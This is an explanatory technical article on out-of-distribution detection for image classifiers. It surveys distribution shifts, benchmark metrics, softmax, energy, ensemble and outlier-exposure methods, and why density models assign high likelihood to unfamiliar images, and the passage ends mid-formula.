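# Out-of-distribution detection: methods based on feature correlations and their limits in new environments

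## What counts as out of distribution, and how is a detector judged?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning model receives data from conditions unlike those it was trained on. A model that sorts photographs of food into dishes will also assign a dish to a selfie, because it can only output dishes. An OOD detector runs alongside the model and flags such inputs so that a person or a safer fallback can take over. Detection matters most where a wrong answer does damage, as when a driving system encounters an object absent from its training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the name to 2017, though the work overlaps heavily with older fields such as anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition.

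Some detectors use the model's uncertainty, and some estimate how probable the input is given the training data. Others check whether features (measured properties of an input, or values that the model computes from it) still occur together as they did in training. Checking correlations can reveal a change in conditions even when no single measurement is unusual. Whether it works depends on what "distribution" means, and the literature uses the word loosely.

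### Kinds of shift

A labelled training set consists of pairs, an input x and a label y. The distribution behind it is the joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of each input together with each label. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

The joint distribution P(x, y) is the product of P(x), which describes how often each input occurs, and P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input. A distribution shift is any change in P(x, y) between training and use. Most named types of shift are defined by which factor changes.

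In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. Contrast and brightness change, but the correct label for a pedestrian stays the same. In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, a clinic sees far more influenza in January than in July, but patients with influenza have the same range of symptoms in both months.

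Semantic shift usually means that some inputs belong to none of the training classes. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of a cat and dog classifier that receives an image of a fox. In concept shift, the probability of a label given an input, P(y | x), changes. For example, if a medical body lowers the blood pressure threshold for diagnosing hypertension, the same reading can lead to a different diagnosis. If the inputs stay the same, no detector can identify this change without labels.

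Papers use these names differently. Tamang and colleagues use "semantic shift" for any change in P(y | x), while Hodge and colleagues classify both label shift and concept shift as semantic. When two papers seem to disagree about semantic shift, they may be defining it differently, so it helps to compare their formulas first.

Whether an input counts as OOD depends on which kinds of shift the user wants to detect, a choice that mathematics doesn't settle. Yang and colleagues leave the choice of distribution to the application. For most classifiers they take it to be the distribution of labels, so that only new classes count. For medical images they allow a stricter reading, under which the model should refuse anything that deviates from its training inputs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, treats a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because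 the right answer is still "dog". A hospital could reasonably want a blurry scan to be flagged as OOD.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a strict formal definition: a distribution is OOD relative to a reference distribution when practically all of its probability lies in regions where the reference has practically none. By this definition, photographs of cars are OOD relative to a set of animal pictures, but a change in how often familiar things occur is not enough to make a distribution OOD.

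### One input, a batch, or an environment

Much of the confusion about what detectors can do comes from running together three tasks.

Flagging one input means deciding, for a single x, whether it is familiar. Most published benchmarks test this. Testing a batch means deciding whether a group of new inputs, taken together, could have come from the training distribution. One way to compare two groups is the maximum mean discrepancy, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, computed between whole image sets. It needs a similarity function k, near 1 for almost identical images and near 0 for very different ones. For image sets V and W,

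MMD² = (mean k within V) + (mean k within W) − 2 · (mean k between V and W)

If both sets come from the same distribution, images are as similar across the sets as within them, so the terms roughly cancel. Liang and colleagues used this quantity to measure how far their test sets were from the training data, and concluded that single images are harder to detect as out of distribution when the sets are more alike.

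Recognising a new environment requires more than detecting an unusual batch of inputs. An environment is a set of conditions that fixes the joint distribution of features and labels, such as one hospital's scanners and patients or one country's roads. A hundred consecutive video frames of one street differ, as a group, from a training set that covers the whole city, but the environment is the same. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the vehicles, the weather and the road layout all differ from what its designers expected. In that case the environment has changed, and it stays changed for every later input.

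An environment can be new even though every single feature keeps its old distribution. The Waterbirds dataset, for example, contains pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, each with water or land behind the bird. The background is an environmental feature because it depends on the place and does not define the bird. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained classifiers on versions of the dataset that differ in one number, r. In each version, r is both the share of waterbirds that appear on water and the share of landbirds that appear on land. Suppose that half of all pictures show waterbirds, and that a model trained with r at 0.9 moves to a place where r is 0.1.

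| Share of all pictures | Training (r = 0.9) | New environment (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 45% | 5% |
| Waterbird on land | 5% | 45% |
| Landbird on land | 45% | 5% |
| Landbird on water | 5% | 45% |
| Waterbirds, total | 50% | 50% |
| Water backgrounds, total | 50% | 50% |

The share of water backgrounds is 0.5r + 0.5(1 − r), which equals 0.5 for any r. A monitor that tracks birds and backgrounds separately would therefore detect no change, because only their pairing has changed. Strictly, this is covariate shift, since the bird's body still determines the label, but the accuracy of a classifier that relied on the background alone would fall from 90% to 10%.

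A single picture can't prove that the environment has changed, because one training picture in twenty also showed a landbird on water. The evidence builds up over many pictures. Twenty pictures would include about two mismatched birds under the training conditions and about eighteen under the new ones. The formal definition in *OpenOOD v1.5* doesn't count the new environment as out of distribution, because every kind of picture in it already had a fair probability in training. This definition suits flagging individual inputs, but it misses much of what a user means by a new environment.

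### The test material, near and far

Researchers usually build a test by treating one whole dataset as in-distribution and other datasets that share no classes with it as OOD. These tests often use four image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. CIFAR-100 has 60,000 photographs of the same size in a hundred narrower classes of animals, plants, vehicles and household objects. SVHN contains house-number digits cropped from street-view photographs. ImageNet, in its standard form, has about 1.2 million training photographs in a thousand classes.

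Making sure that two datasets have no classes in common takes some work. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, because their content overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

OOD inputs are near if they closely resemble the training data and far if they clearly differ from it. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) gives standard examples of both. For a model trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images are near OOD because both datasets show animals and vehicles in the same format, while SVHN digits are far OOD.

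Papers define near and far OOD differently. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, near sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far sets also differ obviously in style. For ImageNet, where a thousand varied classes make semantic distance hard to judge, *OpenOOD v1.5* sorts the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. The finding that near OOD is harder on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of how the sets were sorted. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) replaces the two categories with graded levels of semantic and covariate shift, which seems more accurate.

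### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector assigns each input a detection score S(x) and compares it with a threshold λ. A very simple score is the classifier's largest class probability. If no class gets much probability, the input may be unfamiliar. Ming and colleagues use high scores to mean "familiar", while Zhang and colleagues use them to mean "unusual". Either convention works as long as the reader knows which one is in use.

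Researchers usually set the threshold λ so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. For example, given 10,000 in-distribution images that the model did not train on, they set λ so that the detector flags the 500 most unusual by score. This method needs no OOD examples. It fixes the false alarm rate at 5% of in-distribution inputs, but not the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses.

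FPR95 is the fraction of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as in-distribution when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better, and a detector that guesses at random scores 95%. The name stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", which confuses people because "positive" here means in-distribution, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector failed to flag. Liang and colleagues defined it this way in 2017, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the same definition. Some papers instead report the true negative rate at 95% true positive rate, which is 1 − FPR95.

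Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, so their "FPR@95" is the share of familiar inputs that raise a false alarm when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. Other papers treat familiar inputs as the positives. Without the underlying scores, nobody can convert one figure into the other, so tables that use different conventions are not directly comparable.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold λ varies over all its values. *In or Out?* (2023) explains that the area equals the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random in-distribution input, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, though many papers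 report percentages. The value is the same whichever group is labeled "positive".

AUROC differs between near and far pairs. When Fort and colleagues wrote in 2021, several methods had reached close to 99% on a far pair, CIFAR-100 against SVHN, while the best result on a near pair, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, was about 85%. They raised the near figure to 96% with a large model pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet. They also tried the near task by eye and estimated human performance at 96%, though a person had the advantage of only having to remember the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

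A detector can have a good AUROC and a poor FPR95. In the 2017 experiments of Liang and colleagues, the largest-probability score on a CIFAR-10 network reached an AUROC of 95.3% against cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures. Its FPR95 was 34.7%, so it accepted about a third of those pictures as in-distribution. On a CIFAR-100 network tested against random noise, the AUROC was 81.8% and the FPR95 was 95.4%. The noise images must have scored as more unusual than most of the CIFAR-100 photographs but less unusual than the strangest 5%, so at the threshold that accepts 95% of the photographs, the detector did no better than guessing.

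Published results can also overstate a detector's performance if it was tuned on images from the OOD datasets used to test it. Liang and colleagues tuned their detector, ODIN, this way, using 1,000 held-out images from each dataset. Nobody who deploys a detector has such images in advance. *OpenOOD v1.5* instead tunes on separate OOD images whose classes do not appear in the test.

### When novelty is rare

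AUROC and FPR95 compare a detector's scores on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but neither accounts for the relative sizes of the two groups. This is a weakness because unfamiliar inputs may be very rare in actual use.

Suppose a detector screens 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are novel. It flags 90% of the novel inputs and 5% of the rest. That is an FPR95 of 10%, which would be a respectable result on a near-OOD benchmark.

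| | Novel | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Alarms | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |

Ninety of the 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are correct. Someone checking them will look at about 56 alarms for each real novelty, and will probably give up before the end.

On a test set that is half novel, the same detector would raise 45,000 correct alarms and 2,500 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be correct. Many benchmarks are much closer to an even split than to one novel input in a thousand. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that AUROC is not ideal when the base rates of the two groups differ greatly. They added the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the base rate, but this helps only if the test set contains a realistic proportion of novel inputs. For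 half the alarms to be correct in the one-in-a-thousand example, at the same catch rate, the detector could falsely flag at most 0.09% of familiar inputs. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs flags 5% of them, which is far too many.

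## Does a model's own uncertainty reveal unfamiliar inputs?

A classifier already outputs something that looks like a measure of doubt, so the cheapest detectors use that. For an input x, a neural network with K classes computes K raw scores, called logits, f₁(x) to f_K(x). The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(k | x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σⱼ exp(f_j(x))

The probabilities a network assigns to its classes add up to 1 for every input, including inputs that belong to none of the classes. Without a "none of these" option, the network can only represent uncertainty by spreading probability over several classes.

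### Maximum softmax probability and ODIN

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, as a detection score. It requires no extra training and almost no extra computation. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%.

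The same experiments showed that the probability is useful for ranking inputs but can't be taken literally. A classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, yet the AUROC was 90% because confidence on real digits was usually higher. The ranking gets worse when the unfamiliar data resemble the training data. A program that labels parts of speech, trained on *Wall Street Journal* text and tested on weblogs, had an average confidence of 93% on the weblogs and an AUROC of 61%.

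ODIN, the detector of Liang and colleagues, changes this score in two ways. It divides all logits by a temperature T before applying the softmax:

S(x; T) = maxₖ exp(f_k(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(f_j(x)/T)

It also shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

The detector then scores x̃ instead of x. At a high temperature, the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which tends to be larger for familiar images. At T = 1, the spread of those gaps also affects the score and makes detection harder. For example, a familiar picture of a dog has a "cat" logit close to the top and a "truck" logit far below, and this uneven spread lowers its score relative to an unfamiliar picture with the same average gap. The pixel shift helps because small changes to the pixels usually affect a familiar image's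 score more.

ODIN cut the FPR95 for CIFAR-10 against cropped Tiny ImageNet images from 34.7% to 4.3%, with T at 1,000 and ε at 0.0012. It helped much less with near OOD inputs. When Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested it on the other 20, ODIN lowered the FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) replaces the original tuning, which chose a separate ε for each OOD dataset, with a search that needs no OOD data.

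### The energy score

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. If every logit rises by 4, the probabilities stay exactly the same. The energy score keeps this information:

E(x) = −T · log Σₖ exp(f_k(x)/T)

T is usually 1. A low energy marks an input as familiar, but papers often report the negative energy so that high scores mean familiar. The following logits from a three-class classifier show the difference.

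| Input | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 5, 4 | 0.991 | 10.01 |
| B | 6, 1, 0 | 0.991 | 6.01 |

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a real pair of images much like this one. A CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number had maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. Switching from softmax to energy lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on SVHN and a set of textures.

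Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, because training lowers the energy of training examples. This argument seems incomplete, because the standard training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same if all the logits for an input rise by the same amount. The loss therefore doesn't determine the overall level of the logits, which the energy score measures, although trained networks do often produce higher logits for familiar images.

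Energy also depends on differences between classes that have nothing to do with novelty. *TriScore* (2026) notes that some classes get systematically larger logits on in-distribution data, even when the particular input provides no stronger evidence for them. It corrects for this by subtracting each class's average logit on in-distribution data before computing the energy.

### Ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

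All the scores so far come from a single network. An ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Training ten networks takes ten times as much computation as training one. Monte Carlo dropout produces varied predictions with less computation. Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal units to zero at each training step. The Monte Carlo version keeps doing this after training, runs the same input through the network many times and averages the results.

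With several predictions, a detector can separate two sources of doubt. The entropy of a prediction, H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ, measures how spread out it is. For two classes it ranges from 0 bits, when one class has all the probability, to 1 bit for an even split. If p̄ is the average of M predictions p₁ to p_M, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The left side is the predictive entropy, or total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model, and it measures how much the models disagree.

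| Model 1 | Model 2 | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% cat, 50% dog | 50% cat, 50% dog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 99% cat, 1% dog | 1% cat, 99% dog | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99% cat, 1% dog | 99% cat, 1% dog | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

In the first two rows, the averaged prediction is 50% for each animal, so predictive entropy is the same for both. Average entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which is ambiguity in the input itself. For example, a blurred picture could show either animal, and more training data wouldn't resolve the ambiguity. Mutual information estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to determine the model and can be reduced with more data. Mutual information is usually more relevant for OOD detection, although uncertainty about the label is not the same as unfamiliarity.

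The third row is the dangerous case because two models can make the same confident prediction on an input that neither has learned to handle. Networks trained on the same data can easily learn the same spurious correlation. If all the networks in an ensemble recognised waterbirds by the water behind them, the networks would probably all label a landbird on water as a waterbird, and the mutual information would be close to zero.

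### A test under shift, from 2019

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared these methods on data that became steadily less like the training data. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each. The distortions didn't change the correct labels, so this was covariate shift. Ideally, a network's confidence would fall by as much as its accuracy.

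They measured the mismatch with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups. An error of 0.10 means an average gap of ten percentage points. The table gives the median over all distorted versions of each dataset, followed by the 75th percentile, which a quarter of the versions reached or exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
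|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling here means choosing T so that confidence matches accuracy on undistorted validation data, whereas ODIN uses T for a different purpose. It worked well for mild distortions but much less well for strong ones. Ensembles performed best as distortion increased, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones under medium or strong distortion, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't seem to come from size alone.

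Even the ensembles were often wrong when they were confident. In another test, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on ten classes of bacterial DNA, then tested them on a mix of sequences from those classes and sixty unfamiliar ones. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, the best method was right less than 65% of the time.

More recent networks still have the basic problem. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that were about 95% accurate on familiar images. The maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 of 48.2% on near OOD images and 31.7% on far ones. Energy did worse on both, at 61.3% and 41.7%, so the improvement that Liu and colleagues found in 2020 doesn't carry over to every setup. Wan and colleagues didn't test calibration or ensembles, so we can't tell from their results whether the 2019 ranking of ensembles still holds.

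### Why confidence can grow with distance

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a very common type of network becomes more confident as inputs get further from its training data, though it seems natural to expect the opposite. These networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs max(0, t), so it either passes its input t on unchanged or outputs zero.

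1. As long as no unit switches between zero and non-zero output, the network only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds constants. Each logit is then a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. The on-off patterns of the units divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. Within each region, one linear formula per logit applies.
3. Take an input x and move outwards in a straight line through the points αx, with α growing. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves a region never comes back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
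4. In that last region, each logit has the form f_k(αx) = α·s_k + a_k, where the slope s_k depends on the direction of travel. Unless two classes tie for the steepest slope, the gap between the top logit and every other one grows without limit, and the largest softmax probability approaches 1.

Suppose the logits of two classes have slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 and equal constants, so the gap between them is 0.2α. The network is 88% confident at α = 10 and 99.995% confident at α = 50, even though the second point is five times further out. The proof requires only the mild condition that no two logits share the same weights within a region, and the result holds for almost every direction.

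Temperature scaling can't fix this, because if the logits are divided by 1,000, the network still reaches the same confidence 1,000 times further away. Hein and colleagues add that ODIN's pixel shift raises confidence further. The energy score also fails if the top logit keeps rising along the line, because inputs further out then score as more familiar. An ensemble may do better, since its members can become confident in different classes, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they will disagree.

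The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without bound. Pixel values have fixed limits, so it doesn't apply directly to photographs and can't by itself explain why a CIFAR-10 network is confident about an image of a house number. It also doesn't hold for every kind of classifier. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs fade with distance from the training examples, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data. For ReLU networks, they proposed adding noise images during training and penalising confident predictions on them.

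### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used real data in place of noise. Their method, outlier exposure, trains the classifier on its normal task and also on an auxiliary set of outliers, for which the target is an equal probability for every class. In its usual form the loss is

loss = (classification loss on training data) + α · KL(U ‖ p(· | outlier))

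U is the uniform distribution, which assigns each class a probability of 1/K. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the prediction is uniform and grows as the prediction moves away from uniform. The weight α sets how much the outliers count. Training for low confidence on these outliers is meant to lower the network's confidence on kinds that were not in the training data as well.

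The gains can be large. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 network with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of web images, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR. The average FPR95 over the six test sets was 8.5%, compared with 51.0% for the softmax score without outliers. They also tried an energy-based loss that penalises training images whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below another, so it does fix the level of the logits. This lowered the average to 3.3%.

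How far such a detector generalises depends on the outliers used to train it. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal solution of the energy version is equivalent to that of a binary classifier that separates the training data from the chosen outliers. Training sets no target output for inputs that resemble neither group, so the result depends on how the network extrapolates. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) found that random natural images were not very informative as outliers for MVTec-AD, a dataset of manufactured products, and that the method struggles when anomalies are subtle. A network can learn to distinguish bottles from natural scenes without learning to detect hairline cracks in bottles.

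Papadopoulos, Shaikh and Rajati (2019) point out in *Why Should We Combine Training and Post-Training Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that the training has the side effect of lowering confidence on familiar inputs too. Their loss has an extra term that keeps average confidence on the training set close to training accuracy.

AOE, a 2026 method from Wan and colleagues, changes the training target for outliers. Uniform targets treat a school bus as equally unlike a cat, a dog and a truck, which discards useful information. AOE instead takes the network's prediction for the outlier, softens it with a learned temperature, and trains the network towards the result. The school bus can then stay closer to "truck" than to "cat" while confidence falls. The table shows FPR95 under the *OpenOOD v1.5* protocol. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

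| Training data and test | Softmax, no outliers | Outlier exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 48.2% | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 31.7% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 54.8% | 30.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 58.7% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 54.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 35.4% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

AOE improves on ordinary outlier exposure in every row, but the gains are small except for far OOD on CIFAR-100. The benefit of using outliers at all varies much more. On CIFAR-100, ordinary outlier exposure cut the near-OOD figure by 24 points but the far-OOD figure by only 4, probably partly because the outliers and one of the near-OOD test sets came from different classes of the same dataset, Tiny ImageNet. On ImageNet-200, where the outliers came from the remaining 800 ImageNet classes, ordinary outlier exposure barely changed the far-OOD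 FPR95 and lowered the AUROC from 90.1% to 88.2%.

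## Can a density model recognise unfamiliar inputs?

A density model learns how probability is distributed over inputs, whereas a classifier assigns probabilities to classes. The density p(x) must integrate to 1 over all possible inputs, so when training raises it on the training examples, it has to fall elsewhere. If p(x) is small, the training data probably contained little that resembled x, so low density seems a natural sign that an input is OOD. Christopher Bishop proposed this method for neural networks in 1994. It needs no labels and no OOD examples.

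Researchers have mostly tested this with three kinds of density model. A normalising flow learns a reversible transformation between images and Gaussian noise, and calculates an image's density from that of the matching noise. An autoregressive model predicts the probability of each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplies these probabilities. A variational autoencoder learns to compress an image into a short code and rebuild it, and approximates the image's density.

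The likelihood of an input x is the value p(x) that the model assigns to it. Papers on images usually report it in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) / D, where D is the number of values in the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so D is 3,072. Fewer bits per dimension mean a higher likelihood. Papers on text use a related measure, perplexity.

### The CIFAR-10 and SVHN reversal

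In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10 and then measured the likelihood it assigned to SVHN house numbers. They repeated the test with FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and the handwritten digits of MNIST.

| Glow trained on | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images |
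|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 bits (CIFAR-10) | 2.389 bits (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 bits (FashionMNIST) | 1.833 bits (MNIST) |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images the higher likelihood. For the model trained on CIFAR-10, the gap is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image, so the density of an average house number is about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of an average CIFAR-10 photograph. PixelCNN (an autoregressive model) and a variational autoencoder showed the same reversal, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models didn't remove it. A Glow model trained on SVHN, however, gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers, so the effect runs in only one direction.

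Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones doesn't solve the problem. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) treated low likelihood as a sign of novelty for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 8.3% on SVHN's house numbers, 60.9% on traffic signs and 100% on random noise. Reversing the rule would detect the house numbers but miss the noise.

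### High density, but almost no probability

Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability. The standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is a good example. Its density is

p(x) = (2π)^(−500) · exp(−‖x‖² / 2)

The density of a 1,000-dimensional standard normal distribution is highest at the origin. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of the squares of 1,000 standard normal variables. Each square has a mean of 1, so the sum averages 1,000. Samples therefore lie about √1000 ≈ 31.6 from the origin, and nearly all of them fall in a shell between 29 and 34, called the typical set. The density at the origin is e⁵⁰⁰ times the density at 31.6, but so little volume lies close to the origin that practically no sample lands there. A detector that flags only low densities would therefore rate the origin as the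 most familiar point.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed in a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), that house numbers are a similar case. The CIFAR-10 model never generates images that look like them, despite their high density. An image of one constant colour is a more extreme example, needing only 0.589 bits per dimension in the 2018 experiments.

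The pixel statistics fit this picture. SVHN has roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10, but its variance is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel, so its images sit closer to the middle of the distribution. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the gap in average log-likelihood between the two datasets as

½ · Tr[H · (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)]

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the shared mean and each Σ is a covariance matrix. For a simplified Glow, they showed that the curvature is negative for practically any choice of weights. Lower variance then gives higher likelihood. Turning the colours of images towards grey also raised their likelihood, as the formula predicts.

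If familiar inputs lie in the typical set, a detector should flag likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. The 2019 test does this for a batch of M inputs:

ε̂ = | (1/M) Σₘ (−log p(xₘ)) − Ĥ |

Ĥ is the average of −log p over the training set. The detector flags the batch if ε̂ exceeds a threshold set using random batches of held-out familiar data. The table shows the share of unfamiliar batches that the detector flagged. NotMNIST contains images of letters.

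| Model and training data | OOD data | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The last row shows the main weakness of a test that uses only likelihoods. It can't separate two groups whose likelihoods match, and the NotMNIST letters had almost the same likelihoods as the clothing. The same thing happened with a Glow model trained on celebrity portraits and tested on CIFAR-10. The model trained on CIFAR-10 flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each.

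The test also assumes that the inputs in a batch are either all familiar or all unfamiliar. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) consider this unrealistic for most applications. The assumption is more reasonable when the environment changes, because the change affects every later input.

### Simple images and predictable pixels

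Typicality describes where the house numbers lie, but not why a model trained on frogs and trucks puts them there. Serrà and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the images. They compressed images with standard lossless formats such as PNG and found a correlation below −0.9 between compressed size and likelihood under CIFAR-10 models. In a controlled test, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose as the images became simpler.

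Kirichenko and colleagues found a mechanism inside normalising flows. Many flows consist of coupling layers, each of which leaves some of the pixels unchanged (x_kept) and transforms the others (x_changed):

y = (x_changed + t(x_kept)) · exp(s(x_kept))

A neural network computes the shift t and the scale s.

1. Each layer adds the sum of its s values to the log-likelihood, so training favours large values of s.
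2. A large s also magnifies whatever is left after the shift, which pushes the output away from the centre of the Gaussian and lowers the likelihood.
3. The layer can therefore afford a large s only where −t is a good prediction of the changed pixels.
4. If the kept pixels form a checkerboard, every changed pixel has kept neighbours. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so the network can predict them without recognising any object.

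A flow trained on clothing predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits well, although it had never seen a digit. The correlations it had learned hold in almost any structured image, so they do little to distinguish the training set from other images. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that the architecture can represent the difference between two datasets by training flows explicitly to separate them, but ordinary likelihood training does not teach flows to do this.

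A detector based on total likelihood would also have great difficulty detecting broken correlations. Among the Waterbirds training pictures with r at 0.9, a landbird on water is one-ninth as common as a landbird on land. An ideal density model would therefore give the rarer pairing a log-likelihood only log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits lower, other things being equal. The average log-likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN images is about a thousand times larger, and it comes largely from how simple the images are.

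### Correcting the likelihood

One remedy subtracts what a less specific model already explains. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat each input as a background component plus a meaningful component. They train a second model, p₀, on copies of the training data in which they have randomly replaced some of the values, usually 10% to 20%. This destroys meaningful patterns but leaves the general statistics roughly intact. The score is

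LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

If both models fit the background equally well, its contribution cancels, and a low score suggests an OOD input. With an autoregressive model, the AUROC rose from 9.5% to 93.0% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and from 8.9% to 99.4% for clothing against digits.

The gain was much smaller on DNA from bacteria, where the unfamiliar inputs came from classes discovered later. The plain likelihood depended heavily on the share of G and C in a sequence and had an AUROC of 62.6%. The ratio reached 75.5%, better than the other methods compared but not good enough for diagnosis. Ren and colleagues also tuned the amount of noise on a separate set of OOD examples, although they report that simulated examples can be used instead.

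Serrà and colleagues use a compressor in place of the second model:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

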